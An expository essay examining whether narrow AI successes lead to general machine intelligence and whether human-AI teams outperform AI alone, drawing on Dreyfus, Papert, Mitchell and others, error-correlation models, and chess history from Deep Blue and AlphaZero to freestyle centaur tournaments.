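# Whether progress on single tasks leads to general machine intelligence, and whether human-AI teams beat AI alone

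## The two claims and the terms they use

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have written programs that match or beat people at particular tasks, at first simple games and geometry proofs, later chess and the reading of some medical images. Two claims about these programs often appear together. The first is that a machine can master chess, driving or forecasting and still lack a general, human-like mind, so a gap between people and machines will last. People often use this gap to defend the second claim, that a person working with an AI will do better than the AI alone. The second claim matters more immediately in practice, because hospitals and software firms have to decide whether a person should have a say in the final answer.

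The argument for teams is that people have some capacity that machines lack and that helps with the task, so a team combining it with the machine's own strengths will give better answers than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) opens with a version of this reasoning: general intelligence lets people reason about diverse problems, while computing power lets AI systems do specific tasks that people find difficult. The paper's pooled results went against this reasoning on average. The paper also gives stricter conditions for a team to outperform both partners, which a person's general intelligence does not guarantee on a given task. The person has to be better at some parts of the task, the AI has to be better at others, and each part has to go to the right partner.

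### Narrow and general systems

A narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as a chess program. A general-purpose model is a single trained system that people use for many tasks it was not specifically built to do. The main examples are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, translate or write code. General ability is competence across many kinds of task, including new ones the system has not been specially prepared for.

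A general-purpose model does not necessarily have general ability. It may translate, write code and summarise contracts, and still do badly on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. How general its ability is will therefore be a matter of degree, and something to test. Similarly, a large bundle of narrow programs would not have general ability just because it covered many tasks, since it might be useless for a new one.

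### Three readings of "human-like mentality"

Whether the gap will last depends on what machines supposedly lack, and people mean at least three different things by a "human-like mind."

Some people use "general machine intelligence" to mean doing well at roughly the range of things people can do. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would "in a visible future" match the range to which people had applied their minds. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes the talk in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Results on many varied tasks, especially tasks new to the system, are direct evidence about such a prediction. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, can therefore count for or against it, as long as the answers did not leak into the training material.

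Others mean human-like ways of learning and reasoning. Two systems can reach the same score in different ways, so total scores are weak evidence here. Better evidence is how many examples a system needs in order to learn, whether its skill survives a small change in the task, and which cases it gets wrong. In 1961, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell compared the step-by-step record of a problem-solving program with that of a person at work and found a partial match. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, instead compared the errors that people and image-recognition programs made on the same distorted photographs. On some pictures, all six human judges were right and highly confident, while at least four of the five programs were wrong. On others, at least four programs were right and at most one person was. People and programs made different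 kinds of mistake even where their overall accuracy was similar.

The remaining reading concerns understanding and experience: whether a machine understands what its words mean, and whether it feels like anything to be that machine. Benchmarks cannot settle this because they score only outputs, and two people can agree about every output a machine will ever produce while disagreeing about whether it has experiences. Dreyfus noticed that philosophers were already arguing this way in 1965. They assumed a robot whose behaviour was indistinguishable from a person's, then asked when anyone would be justified in saying that it was thinking. Evidence on experience would have to be less direct. It might come from a theory of which features of a brain give rise to experience and an inspection of whether a machine shares them, but no such theory is generally accepted. Introspection is a poor substitute.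 The mathematician Seymour Papert, replying to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, warned against using it to decide questions about machines, as if we could learn what a computer can do from how it feels to be human.

"Understanding" is the harder of the two words to define. Many people use it to mean an ability, such as applying an idea in a new setting. In that sense, it falls under broad performance or human-like reasoning, and tests provide evidence about it.

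### When a team counts as better

"AI alone" means the AI's result on a task when no person contributes to its answers or changes them. A human-AI team is any arrangement in which a person and an AI both shape the result. In most experiments, the AI gives advice and the person makes the final decision. Replacing the AI's answer with another is called an override. In a division of labour, the person and the AI do different parts of the task. A chess player who chooses moves together with a chess program is called a centaur. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team may exchange information and reach an answer that neither member would have given alone.

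Suppose that a person answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI answers 85% correctly, and the two together reach 80%. Vaccaro and colleagues call this augmentation, because the team did better than the person alone. They call it synergy only when a team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, and this team did worse than the AI. Whether the team is a success depends on whether the AI could have worked unattended. If the law or safety rules that out, the team gains ten points over the person alone. Otherwise, involving the person lowered accuracy by five points.

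Augmentation is also easy to achieve. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) notes that a person with a more accurate AI can improve by always following its advice, which raises the question of why the person is involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons. When the AI is the stronger partner, the claim that a team beats AI alone requires synergy, not just augmentation.

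Many researchers use "complementarity" for what Vaccaro and colleagues call "synergy". *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) uses "complementarity" for teams that outperform either people or AI systems alone. Steyvers and colleagues use it when a person paired with a program beats both a pair of people and a pair of programs, so results described as complementarity are not always comparable.

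### Error correlation

How much room there is for synergy depends on error correlation, the degree to which the person and the AI go wrong on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the standard formula. If h is the person's error rate, m the machine's and ρ the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = h × m + ρ × √(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m)).

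With h = 0.30 and m = 0.15, as in the example above, the formula gives the following counts, rounded, for 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 595 | 660 | 700 |
| Only the AI right | 255 | 190 | 150 |
| Only the person right | 105 | 40 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 110 | 150 |
| Best score from choosing between the two answers | 95.5% | 89% | 85% |
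| Share of disagreements the team must settle correctly to equal the AI | 71% | 83% | 100% |

If the errors are independent, the person in this example is right on 105 questions that the AI gets wrong. The person can improve on the AI's score only on these questions, and only if the team knows when to override the AI. Always siding with the AI settles 71% of the disagreements correctly, so the team has to exceed that figure to beat the AI alone. A team that scores 80% overall settled only about 57% of them correctly. As the correlation between errors rises, the person has less to add and the team needs finer judgement about when to override. At a correlation of about 0.64, the person is right on no question that the AI gets wrong. The table covers only teams that pick one of two existing answers. A team that reaches a new answer through conversation could exceed these limits.

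How much the person knows about the AI also matters. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model a person who combines a private estimate with an AI's estimate. If the person knows exactly how the two estimates relate to the truth, any non-redundant information in the AI's estimate can improve the result. If the person does not know how closely the AI tracks the truth, improvement is much harder to guarantee. It is guaranteed when the AI tracks the truth at least a little and the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, in proportion to the correlation. Byun and Wilder then found positive correlations between the errors of people and of language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Telling the models to concentrate on factors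 that others might have missed lowered the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder compare the combined result with the person alone, so this difficulty already affects augmentation.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the stricter test for synergy, which requires the team to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In its model, people tend to treat the AI's advice as new information even when it repeats what they know. Synergy is then possible only if the person's knowledge and the AI's do not overlap too much. When the overlap is moderate, synergy occurs only if the AI's ability is in a middle range, because people misuse a weak AI's advice and do worse as a result, while a very strong AI does better without the person.

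### Why neither claim settles the other

None of these conditions refers to a general mind, so a lasting gap in general ability may be irrelevant to the task. A pocket calculator has no general ability, yet letting a mathematician amend its answers would not improve its long multiplication. If the gap is in experience, the inference that human-AI teams do better is weaker still, because a machine's lack of experience implies nothing about its error rate.

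Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the same thing with real people. The researchers changed the task but kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, people 81%, and the team 90%. Participants brought any general ability they had and the AI lacked to both tasks, but it produced synergy only with the birds, where people were also better than the AI at the task itself. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

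A team can also win without such a gap. Steyvers and colleagues found that the combined answers of two people, weighted by confidence, were more accurate than those of one person, and nobody would explain this by saying that one of the two lacked a kind of mind the other had. They estimated that the correlation in underlying confidence was about 0.7 between two people, about the same between two programs, and only about 0.4 between a person and a program. A difference in kind can therefore help a team, because its members are less likely to make the same errors. This would hold just as well if the machine were the more general of the two.

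The clearest case is *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 saw pairs of research abstracts, one genuine and one with altered results, and had to pick the genuine one. The models were somewhat more accurate than the experts. Yet adding human judgements improved every team of models, and a model gained more from a human partner than from another model. This was possible because people and models found different items hard, and both tended to be right more often when they were more confident. Without the confidence ratings, the advantage of including a person was no longer reliable.

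This shows that a weaker partner can add something, though under favourable conditions. A formula combined the answers, so no person had to decide when to override the AI. Yáñez and colleagues also chose models and test items that kept the difference in accuracy small, because they expected a weaker partner to add little to a vastly superior one, and nothing to one that is never wrong.

### Licklider and Dreyfus on partnership

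Early advocates of human-computer partnership disagreed about whether it needed a lasting gap between human and machine abilities. For *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) drew on a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data into comparable form. He admitted that one person was a poor sample, but concluded that machines could do most of this work better. He proposed that people set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and deal with very unlikely situations, while computers turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and do the routine work between decisions.

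Licklider promised that the partnership would outperform "man alone", which is a claim of augmentation. He was willing to concede that machines by themselves would dominate thinking in the distant future, and claimed only a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. One Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines could do much military problem solving on their own. That left about 15 years to use the partnership once it existed, though Licklider added that it might be 10 or 500.

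Dreyfus started from the opposite view but gave similar advice. He believed that digital computers could not reproduce certain human ways of processing information, so he said that researchers could do "nothing directly" at once toward building intelligent machines and should think of cooperation in the short run. He credited Bar-Hillel, Oettinger and Pierce with proposals for a symbiosis of people and computers, and quoted Rosenblith on the prospect of the two together doing "things that neither of them can do alone", which comes close to synergy. His own example was a chess player who finds the interesting part of a position and then has a machine count out the alternatives, an arrangement chess players later called a centaur. His case for partnership rested on a gap between people and digital computers specifically. He left open the possibility that, in the long run, another kind of machine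 would process information as people do.

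## The argument that success at single tasks does not lead to a general mind

Dreyfus argued early on that computers could get better at some tasks without coming any closer to human intelligence. Later critics said similar things about newer machines. They disagree about what exactly machines lack, but most of their arguments fit one pattern:

1. A machine can do a task by means that do not transfer to other tasks.
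2. General ability is not a sum of such solutions.
3. Current methods produce only such solutions.
4. Future methods will not differ in this respect.

So the gap in general ability between people and machines will last.

The first two premises are easy to support. A program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up each position in a table, but even a thousand such tables would not help it with a new game. These premises show only that success at a task does not guarantee general ability, since another machine might do the same task by a method that also works on other tasks. A critic has to look at how today's machines work, or test them on unfamiliar tasks, to show that they lack general ability. If the critic also claims that the gap will last, that requires a reason to think future machines will have the same limits.

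*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses the "narrow and general dilemma", the observation that many AI agents get excellent results on specific tasks but cannot solve as wide a range of problems as people can. This observation is about current agents, so someone could accept it and still expect a general machine within a few years.

### The first-step fallacy

When a machine does something impressive, journalists and companies often describe it as a first step toward general intelligence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) gives examples involving the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3. She counts this view among four common fallacies about AI. People assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum, and that any advance in narrow intelligence therefore brings general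 intelligence closer.

Dreyfus called the belief that success at single tasks is progress toward general intelligence the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle that AI researchers kept running into. Mitchell describes common sense as vast knowledge of the everyday world and the ability to use it to recognise situations, predict what will happen and decide what to do.

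The monkey comparison works because we already know how people got to the moon. Nobody knows how to build general AI, so it is harder to say which early results are steps toward it. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert used an example from aviation to make nearly the opposite point. The Wright brothers' aircraft stayed up for only twelve seconds at Kitty Hawk, but the brothers had stopped trying to build an inherently stable aircraft and had made one unstable enough for a pilot to control. Spectators could not see that this change in design was what mattered. To judge whether an early result is a step toward general AI, one has to examine the method as well as the performance.

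Success can also count as evidence without being a guarantee. Let G be the hypothesis that a method will eventually lead to general ability, and let S be some success the method has had. Bayes' rule gives

P(G | S) = P(S | G) × P(G) / [P(S | G) × P(G) + P(S | not G) × P(not G)].

Suppose someone initially thinks G is 20% likely. If the method had a 90% chance of succeeding at chess whether or not G is true, a win leaves the probability at 20%. If one system instead succeeds at fifty unrelated tasks, and this had a 90% chance of happening if G is true and a 30% chance if G is false, the probability rises to about 43%.

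The numbers are made up, but they show where Dreyfus went too far. He eventually wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress toward AI. That conclusion may be fair when each program is built for its own task, but it is much harder to defend once a single system can do many of those tasks.

### The belief that chess would need a general mind

Some of AI's founders assumed that a machine could not master chess without something close to general intelligence. Newell, Shaw and Simon suggested in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

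The size of the game made this plausible. Papert took 30 as a reasonable number of legal moves for an average chess position. Looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 30⁶ sequences, or 729 million. In checkers, with about seven legal moves per position, the figure is about 118,000. It seemed that a strong chess program would have to pick out the few moves worth considering, as a human master does.

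Simon and his students asked chess masters to think aloud while they played, hoping to turn the masters' rules of thumb into programs. In 1958, Simon predicted that a computer would be champion within ten years. Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, writes that Simon was wrong about how a computer would win as well as when. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mainly by fast calculation, and one of its programmers said it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way".

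In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the same assumption as Simon. In a passage that Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone. He speculated that a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis recalls that this seemed far-fetched to him even at the time.

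Deep Blue is good evidence that a machine can do a very demanding task by means that do not transfer. But its victory was also awkward for Dreyfus, who had agreed with Simon that strong chess required human-like judgement. White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, describes how Dreyfus sorted problems into four classes:

- Associative problems, such as replacing words with the help of a mechanical dictionary, were fully within reach of the programs of his time.
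- Simple formal problems, such as games in which a program can count out the moves, were also within reach.
- Complex formal problems, including chess and Go, were only partly within reach, because a player has to grasp the whole position to know which of its features matter.
- Non-formal problems, which depend on context and on telling essential features from inessential ones, were out of reach in principle.

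Computers then beat the best human chess players largely by counting out possible moves, which Dreyfus had thought insufficient. He was right that a machine could do well at a task without a general mind, but his method of predicting which tasks was unreliable.

Hofstadter later changed his mind about AI more broadly. In a podcast interview from June 2023, he described a future in which AI systems become more intelligent than people and humanity recedes into the background. He found the speed of this terrifying and said that "everything that I used to believe was the case is being overturned". He had strongly criticized the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, though *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023) adds that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. One expert's change of mind is weak evidence about what machines can do, but it is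 consistent with the lesson of Deep Blue that a narrow program can win at chess and that a later method may still be less narrow.

### Judging machines as if they were people

Brooks (2017), a roboticist, explains that we read so much into a single success because we constantly estimate what other people can do from the few things we see them do. If a stranger gives us clear directions, we might reasonably ask them how to pay for the bus as well. If someone tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could supply the caption but could not answer either question. Brooks says we mistake performance for competence when we assume that a system that can do the first can also do the second.

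The inference works for people because they pick up these abilities together. Anyone who has learned to recognise a game of Frisbee has also come across parks, babies and weather. A system trained only to match labels to pictures has no such background.

Mitchell gives shortcut learning as another reason for caution. A system may get the right answers for the wrong reasons by relying on statistical patterns in its training data, and it will then make mistakes when those patterns are missing. By 2021, programs had scored above the measured human level on several language benchmarks, including one with "reading comprehension" in its name, and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading. Mitchell objected that the benchmarks tested only a very limited version of each skill, and that many let programs succeed by shortcuts.

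These criticisms support the premise that current methods produce only narrow solutions, but they describe the methods of 2017 and 2021. General-purpose models that accept images can now answer Brooks's questions about Frisbees, so his example no longer supports the premise. His warning against inferring broader ability from performance on a task still holds, because a model that answers all his questions may fail at something easy for any person who could answer them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) counts this warning among the most relevant to today's excitement about AI.

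Brooks thinks general AI is possible in principle and says he would never have started working on AI otherwise, but he expects it to take much longer than many pundits do. He describes the success of deep learning, in which many-layered neural networks learn from data, as an isolated event that took thirty years to develop and that nobody predicted. He therefore warns against expecting equally large gains at regular intervals. He also says that more such events may come, and that no law determines how often. This makes it hard to be confident that future methods will be as narrow as the ones he criticised.

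### Stable worlds and abduction

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies decision-making, thinks that where current methods fail depends on the kind of problem. Decision theorists call a situation a small world if we know every state the future might take and all the consequences, and a large world if we don't or if the possibilities change unexpectedly. According to his "stable-world principle", complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. This would explain why programs can beat everyone at chess and Go, while complex algorithms typically do no better than simple ones at predicting which defendants will reoffend.

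Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to estimate the share of doctor visits related to flu. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the system on data from 2003 to 2007. It learned that flu cases are high in winter and low in summer, so when swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, its estimates were too low for months. In response, the engineers increased the number of variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Gigerenzer compares the system with a rule that uses the most recent week's figure as the prediction for this week. Between 2007 and 2015, the average error was 9% for the rule and 20% for Google's system.

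This is good evidence that a complicated model can do badly when conditions change. It is much weaker evidence about how people compare with machines, because the simple rule that won was also an algorithm, which a computer could run without human judgement. Gigerenzer also cites a later study in which no model beat the simple rule at predicting flu one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network predicted best at three to four weeks. So even on an unstable problem, the better method depended on how far ahead it had to predict.

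People can also make a problem more stable. In an article on Fractal's website, Gigerenzer expects cars to drive themselves within restricted areas. He thinks they will need a stable environment and more predictable people, and that humans may eventually lose the right to drive. Machines could then take over driving without becoming any more general, because people would have changed the task to suit the machines.

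In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Larson (2021) argues that AI lacks a type of reasoning that general intelligence needs. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction generalises from examples, and abduction guesses at what would explain a surprising observation. Someone who comes home to an open window and mud on the sill might suspect a burglar, or might suspect that their son forgot his keys again and climbed in. A tally of past open windows would not show which explanations are worth considering. Larson argues that AI systems rely on deduction and induction, that abduction does not reduce to either, and that nobody knows how to program it. On this view, narrow AI has succeeded on the easier problems, and those successes bring general intelligence no nearer.

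Larson treats the future of general AI as a scientific unknown and does not claim that it is impossible. His case therefore depends mostly on whether systems that learn from examples are unable to find good explanations. Researchers can partly test this by giving a system surprising facts that its training data did not cover and checking its explanations. If a system did well, a defender of Larson could reply that it had reached the explanations by some process other than abduction. But that reply would shift the argument from what machines can do to whether they reason like humans.

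### Ruling out methods that do not exist yet

Dreyfus made a bolder claim than Brooks or Larson, because his limit applied to every digital computer. In a 1968 memo, Papert mainly attacked how Dreyfus had reached that conclusion. He complained that Dreyfus took technical problems Newell and Simon had reported for particular programs and declared them obstacles for all possible programs. For example, Dreyfus noticed that an experimental robot took minutes to pick up a block and concluded that the outlook for a ping-pong robot was poor. Papert replied that the researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to write and change. The time fell by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's paper was in press. Dreyfus had also not asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

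Papert used chess to challenge Dreyfus, who had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess and had twice told the story of a ten-year-old who beat one. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert asked whether Dreyfus's claim that digital computers could not behave intelligently was also only about the present.

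Papert also accused Dreyfus of holding machines to a standard that no person meets. Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on horses would have to ignore some factors that might matter, such as a jockey's quarrel with the owner, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert pointed out that people also ignore such factors, and so sometimes do worse than other people.

The two men agreed more than the memo's tone suggests. Papert thought a program that did just one thing well was more like an idiot savant than an intelligent person. He expected an intelligent system to be large because it would need a great deal of knowledge. They disagreed about what the failures of small programs proved. A project might fail because no finite machine can do the task, because researchers lack the right theory, or because there is too little money or too few talented people. Only the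 first cause would be permanent. To show that people will keep their lead, a critic would also need to show that people don't have the same limit.

None of this meant that general machines were close in 1968. Simon had declared in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work that a man can do, a claim Mitchell includes in her history of overconfident predictions. Papert argued, correctly, that slow progress does not prove there is a limit.

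Papert then made a similar mistake. In the 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt had developed perceptrons, early neural networks that learned to classify patterns. In a 1969 book, Papert and Marvin Minsky showed that a single-layer perceptron needed an impractically large number of components for certain simple tasks, such as telling whether the number of active points in an image was odd or even. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, point out that the mathematics did not apply to networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" about those. Almost everyone in the field assumed that neural networks were finished, and Rosenblatt lost his research funding. Yet Mitchell, writing in 2021, credits many-layered networks with all the major AI advances of the previous decade.

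Minsky and Papert were experts, and their results about single-layer networks were correct, but they were wrong about a closely related method. Anyone who says that no future method will be general is making a similar judgement about many more machines, most of which nobody has described.

In *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about his 2022 book, Gigerenzer describes a deep neural network as a sophisticated form of regression, the statistical technique of fitting a formula to data. He concludes that it will never turn itself into a superintelligence, just as a car with a million horsepower would still be a car. But adding layers to perceptrons did more than make them faster, because it removed limits that a single layer had. Calling a network a regression does not settle whether more layers, more data or different training can produce general ability. Even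 if Gigerenzer is right about neural networks, some other method might succeed.

### Changing the test after each success

AI researchers often complain that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine meets the old definition. Papert made an early version of this complaint. He argued that a critic can call a chess program unintelligent because people programmed it. If the program learns, the critic can object that it learned under artificial conditions and not through conversation in English. The critic can keep refusing the conclusion by "always demanding one more line of proof".

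The complaint that critics keep changing the test is fair if no result would ever satisfy them. But changing the test can also be a reasonable response to evidence. Hofstadter thought that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it did not, so it made sense to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. One way to avoid the dispute is to choose a measure in advance that does not depend on any particular task. François Chollet tried to do this by defining intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

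Critics and enthusiasts still need to agree on what they are measuring. *On the universal definition of intelligence* asks which agent is more intelligent, one that performs very well on a single problem or one that performs well on a wide range of them. Someone who chooses the first will see far more intelligence in a chess program than someone who chooses the second, even if they agree on everything the program does.

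How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that it is fairly easy to make computers play checkers like an adult and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained that evolution has had about a billion years to develop our senses and movement, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer. We find seeing and walking easy because most of the work is unconscious. Mitchell therefore criticises researchers at Google DeepMind for describing Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". Go is challenging for people, but the psychologist Gary Marcus has suggested that charades is much harder for a machine.

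This weakens arguments on both sides. A machine's victory at something people find difficult may not be a large step toward general ability, and its failure at something any child can do does not show that general ability is far away, because the task's apparent simplicity is just as misleading. The tasks machines still cannot do may need many separate breakthroughs, or most may depend on the same one.

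### Extrapolating from separate subfields

Another version of the argument forecasts that the gap will last because progress is slow. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson described an informal survey in which he asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come toward human-level ability over the previous twenty years. He used their answers to estimate how long the rest would take.

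The calculation is simple. If a subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance in t years, and continues at the same speed, the remaining time is

t × (1 − f) / f.

A subfield that had covered a tenth of the distance in twenty years would need another 180 years at the same pace, or another 380 if it had covered only a twentieth. Small differences in a researcher's guess therefore greatly change the forecast, and it is not obvious how anyone would measure the distance.

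This method has an advantage over general impressions of AI because it relies on people's judgments about the work they know best. It also avoids treating one famous success as a sign of progress everywhere. But it assumes each subfield will keep progressing at its past rate, which is reasonable only if researchers keep using methods that improve at about that rate.

Past rates of progress in separate subfields become a poor guide to the future if someone finds one method that works in all of them. Suppose ten subfields, using ten different methods, have each covered a tenth of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years. Their similar rates may look like strong evidence that human-level ability is nearly two centuries away, but a shared method could change all ten rates. Something like this happened with deep learning, which Mitchell credits with advances in areas including speech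 recognition, machine translation, image recognition, game playing and protein folding. These had largely been separate research problems. A shared method can also meet an obstacle that holds up every subfield at once, so extrapolating from their separate histories could be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

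## Chess, with and without a human partner

After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess players spent years testing whether a person could still improve a computer's play, so chess is relevant to the claim about human-AI teams as well as the one about general intelligence.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the machine they built at IBM, which relied on search and evaluation. Deep Blue tried its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards, assuming each side would choose the best move for itself.

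A shortcut called alpha-beta search saved much of this work. Suppose the machine has found a move that leaves it half a pawn behind after the opponent's best reply. It then looks at a second move, and the first reply it examines leaves it two pawns behind. It can drop the second move without examining any other replies, because the opponent could choose that one.

The system had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips designed for chess. In its longer searches during the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could search every line about 12 moves deep, counting both players' moves, and it searched forcing lines deeper.

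The chips scored a position essentially by adding up the values of the patterns they recognised in it, from a set of about 8,000. To value the rooks, for example, a chip went through the board one file (a column of squares) at a time. It checked whether either side had a pawn on the file, whether enemy pieces guarded the far end, how many rooks could use the file and how close the file was to the centre. It then looked up the value of that combination in a table. If the pawn in a rook's way could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file, the rook got about half the value of an open file. Campbell and colleagues say this detail was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

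People designed most of the patterns and set most of the values by hand. Grandmasters also helped compile a book of about 4,000 opening positions. Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, and the team spent most of the following year improving the evaluation, partly to fix problems seen in those games. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5.

Deep Blue could not have used any of this chess knowledge for another task. Even the circuits that generated its moves formed an eight-by-eight grid, like a chessboard. Its search method was less specialised. The best programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, used a similar method, but programmers had to supply the knowledge of shogi themselves.

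### One method, three players

Twenty years later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself instead of relying on handmade knowledge. It started from random play and knew the rules, but had no human games to study.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and gives two outputs: a probability p for each possible move, and a forecast v of the result, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A search then explores continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that it has not yet examined much. The search produces an improved set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the game ends with an actual result, z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ,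 to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second moves the network's initial probabilities toward those the search produced, and the third discourages very large parameters. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. In shogi, it beat the champion program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws. It also beat an earlier version of DeepMind's Go program by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves. The programs ran on different hardware,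 so the match did not compare their methods alone.

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game. The method was therefore more general than the trained instances, which could each play only one game and shared nothing they had learned.

This is fairly weak evidence against the premise that current methods produce only solutions to single tasks. Chess, shogi and Go have exact rules and a clear result, and a computer can easily play millions of games against itself. Few tasks outside games have all of these features.

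### Centaurs in León and online

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed that people play chess with computers as partners. In June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess. Each player had a computer running a chess program, or engine, and an hour for each game. They drew the match 3–3, and León hosted more of these events until 2002. Since both sides had a person and a computer, these matches could not show whether a person with an engine was better than an engine alone.

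Freestyle tournaments came closer to testing whether human-AI teams beat AI alone, because engines could enter without a human partner. *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 prize fund* (2008), published by the German chess software company ChessBase, defines them as events that allow and encourage help in any form. ChessBase hosted eight on its server between 2005 and 2008, with a group in Abu Dhabi as the main sponsor.

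ZackS, a pair of American amateurs who were good at using chess software, won the first tournament. Many people had expected the sponsor's own machine, Hydra, to win, but neither of the two versions that entered reached the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*. One of those versions played with no human involvement.

Kasparov concluded that how well a player and a machine worked together mattered more than the strength of either. A weak player who worked well with a machine could beat a strong computer and, more surprisingly, a strong player who used a machine badly.

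One tournament is weak evidence for this. The next year, one of the two winners missed the final and, according to ChessBase's *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess*, left his last game to an engine playing alone. A 2022 study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch is better evidence. It compared the same players' results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence between the two. That fits Kasparov's view that working with an engine is a separate skill, though it does not show that someone who knows no chess could do it.

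Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight tournaments. This is probably true of seven, but the result of the second, in 2006, is less clear. Its winner, Zor_champ, used Hydra, and ChessBase could only assume in its report that he had played as a centaur and had not relied on Hydra completely. A year earlier, the version of Hydra that played alone had used the same name.

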